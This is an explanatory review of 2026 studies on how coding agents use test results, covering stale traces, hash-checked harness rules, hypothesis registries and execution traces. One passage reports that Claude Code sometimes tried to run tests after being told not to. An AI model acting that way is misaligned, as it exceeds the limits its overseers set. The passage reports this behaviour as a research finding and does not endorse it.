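A test result describes the code as it was when the test ran, but the result stays in the context after the agent edits that code. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested whether such stale results lead models to break correct programs.

Gao and colleagues saved one wrong and one correct program for each of 27 short Python tasks and started every comparison from these. Ordinary debugging runs would not allow a fair comparison, because the results a model sees affect whether it reaches a correct program, so the groups would differ in which correct programs the model could break. In each branch, a model received a saved program with one kind of information and could revise it once or leave it unchanged. Each condition had 135 branches, five per task.

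A trace here is a short report with the number of tests passed and details of up to three failures. The stale trace came from the wrong program, but the prompt presented it as a report on the correct one. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters:

| Information supplied with a correct program | Broken by the 7B model | Broken by the 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail | 0 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
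| Current trace | 5 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| No result available | 0 of 135 | 10 of 135 |
| Neutral text as long as a trace | 2 of 135 | 17 of 135 |
| Stale trace | 12 of 135 | 34 of 135 |

The 14B model broke 25.2% of the correct programs after a stale trace and 3.0% after a current one. Gao and colleagues made six planned comparisons for each model and used the Holm correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of comparisons. Only the 14B model's difference between stale and current traces remained significant (corrected p = 0.034). Its difference between stale traces and neutral text was not significant (p = 0.39), nor were any of the six comparisons for the 7B model.

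The experiment is good evidence that a model should see current results, but it does not show that stale results do more harm than irrelevant text. The 14B model changed the code in 47.4% of branches with a current trace, 77.8% with neutral text and 81.5% with a stale trace. A current trace shows that the program passes, which gives the model a reason to leave the code alone.

A stale trace, which reports a failure that has since been fixed, can bring back the bug. In one task, the program had to encode text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet, and the wrong version moved it twelve. When the 7B model received the stale trace with the corrected program, it changed the four back to twelve in all five runs. The 14B model did not make this mistake, but stale traces led it to break programs in 12 of the 27 tasks.

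Gao and colleagues also give a condition for when another revision is worth making. Let *q* be the probability that the program is already correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. The probability of a correct program changes by

(1 − *q*)α − *q*β,

which is negative when *q* is greater than α / (α + β). With current traces, the 14B model repaired 120 of 135 wrong programs and broke 4 of 135 correct ones, so another revision would help on average unless the program was already more than 97% likely to be correct. With neutral text, the corresponding limit is 87.5%.

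### Rules for keeping results with their code

To stop stale results from causing edits, Gao and colleagues propose that the harness store every result with a hash of the code and another of the tests. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. The harness then follows five steps:

1. It runs the tests on the current code and stores the result with both hashes.
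2. If a hash does not match the current code or the requested tests, it rejects the result or runs the tests again. A mismatched result can never lead directly to an edit.
3. It asks the model to choose one action: keep the code, supply a patch, or pass the problem to someone else.
4. It tests any patch separately and keeps the earlier version if the patch fails.
5. It stops only when the saved version meets the agreed standard for completion.

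In the shop example, the count of two would carry the hash of the original code. After the agent corrects the date range, that result can no longer justify another edit. It remains valid evidence about what caused the original bug, so the agent should keep it in its hypothesis record.

When Gao and colleagues enforced a version of these rules with the 7B model, it broke none of 135 correct programs, down from 13. But it also repaired fewer wrong programs, 93 of 135 instead of 100, and the rules missed the combined standard the researchers had set in advance. In tests on 24 bugs from real projects, the agents completed so few repairs that any benefit would have been hard to detect. The rules can guarantee that an outdated result does not trigger an edit, but nobody has shown that they help agents fix more bugs.

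Newer models can also rely on outdated observations. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, changed files immediately after an agent had read them, then checked whether its answers to 40 questions matched the new contents:

| What happened to the old file contents | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stayed in the context | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
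| They stayed, with a warning that the file had changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The harness updated them or required a new reading | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The agents could search and read files but not run tests, and the researchers timed the changes to cause trouble, so these error rates don't predict what would happen in ordinary debugging. Still, the warning was much less effective than correcting the context.

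*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks where a result went out of date during the session. No system succeeded on the same task both with and without the change. This is less serious than it sounds, because there were only ten such scenarios, a run had to pass every check, and in both cases the paper examines in detail, the agent also failed without the change.

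### Recording beliefs as well as tests

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a harness that requires an agent to record what it believes and why. Under their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a predicted observation and a probability. To change the probability, it must attach evidence and explain the revision. If the evidence comes from a calculation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the method was sound before the probability can change.

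The registry accepts a verdict of "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below. The agent can shelve a hypothesis it cannot test further, with a reason. It cannot delete earlier entries, so the record shows every revision.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave GPT-5.5 questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours and why. They compared the protocol with an agent that made, carried out and revised plans, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. With the protocol, recording a piece of evidence led directly to a belief update 78% of the time. In one run with the protocol, the agent lowered its confidence in a textbook explanation from 0.50 to 0.14 and raised its confidence in another hypothesis from 0.45 to 0.83.

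Part of this difference comes from the design, because the protocol gave the agent a tool for updating beliefs and the planning agent had none. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers, so the study shows that an agent can follow the procedure, but not that the procedure leads to better conclusions. The study was also in materials science, and the agent had up to 24 hours for each run.

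The protocol also lets the agent choose its own probabilities and judge its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that these hypotheses may have deserved their high probabilities, or the agent may not have tested them severely enough. It is therefore unclear whether the protocol would catch a false diagnosis that the agent held at 0.8 from the start. Weaker models also had trouble using the registry. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any of them.

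### When running code helps

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that banning coding agents from running code made only a small difference to how many bugs they fixed. If the agents had made good use of tests, the ban should have made them fix far fewer. The researchers gave three agents 200 tasks from two versions of SWE-bench. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, they were told not to run tests, and the software the projects needed was not installed.

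Being allowed to run code raised the success rate of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Across all three agents, it turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when it could not run code. It sometimes tried to run tests despite being told not to, but the gap in success rate was still only four points when the researchers blocked the commands on 100 of the tasks.

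A well-chosen test could still be useful despite these results. The bugs came with written reports, and when the two commercial agents solved a bug both with and without running code, they found a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition. The agents also chose their own tests, which often missed the problem. Among the bugs that an agent failed to fix in both conditions but did check, at least one of its own checks had passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex.

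A more detailed record of a failing run can help with some mistakes. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) used traces that show the value of each variable beside the line that set it. They argue that a pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, while finding the faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes five bits. In the shop example, such a trace would show that the date range ends at 00:00 on 31 March.

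Adnan and Kuhn took tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve after five repair attempts. They compared a new series of attempts using one trace with the same number of fresh programs written without feedback. The counts combine all four models:

| Tasks | Failures at the start | Solved with a trace | Solved with fresh programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, practical programming | 1,014 | 299 | 227 |
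| HumanEval, short functions | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 449 | 22 | 29 |

The BigCodeBench count of 299 is 29.5%, though the abstract gives 26.7%. Either figure is higher than the 22.4% for fresh programs. The trace also reduced how often the models resubmitted identical code on those tasks, from 28% to 8%. Showing traces for all the failing tests worked less well than showing one.

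Some of the contest tests were hidden, so the models could not get a trace for them. But traces barely helped on the visible contest tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that the programs often used the wrong algorithm, so the trace was an accurate record of the wrong approach, but they did not classify the mistakes to confirm this. Their explanation would also apply to an agent that has misunderstood what a function should do, because a trace shows only what the function does.

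Comparing passing and failing runs may be more useful than showing raw results. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds where the two kinds of run diverge and adds a short chain of causes to the bug report. Every agent tested fixed significantly more bugs with this diagnosis, and the gains persisted for agents that already ran the same tests. A diagnosis in the context can therefore help a lot when it comes from a comparison that could have identified a different cause.

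### Costly failures and misleading passes

*DistDebug-Bench* found that there is often no easy way to check a diagnosis. Many failures in live services depend on timing, heavy traffic or private data that a test environment lacks. Even an ordinary test suite can take hours to run, and Lin and colleagues note that somebody has to maintain a working environment for every project.

An agent can sometimes test a prediction against existing records instead of reproducing the failure. If the shop's date range stops a day early, earlier monthly totals should leave out every order from the last day of the month. If the cause is a time-zone shift, only orders from the last hour or two should be missing. Comparing an old report with the database would show which cause is right. This works only if the shop kept the necessary data, and the agent has to state its prediction before it looks.

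A passing test can also hide a mistake. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a fix may work only for the cases the tests cover, or a fault in the test system may cause the pass.

Even a correct fix can leave a false explanation in place. Suppose the shop agent extends the date range by one day "to allow for time zones". The change happens to be right, so the original test now passes. The noon test also passes if the agent first runs it after the fix. It would have exposed the false explanation only if the agent had run it on the original code.
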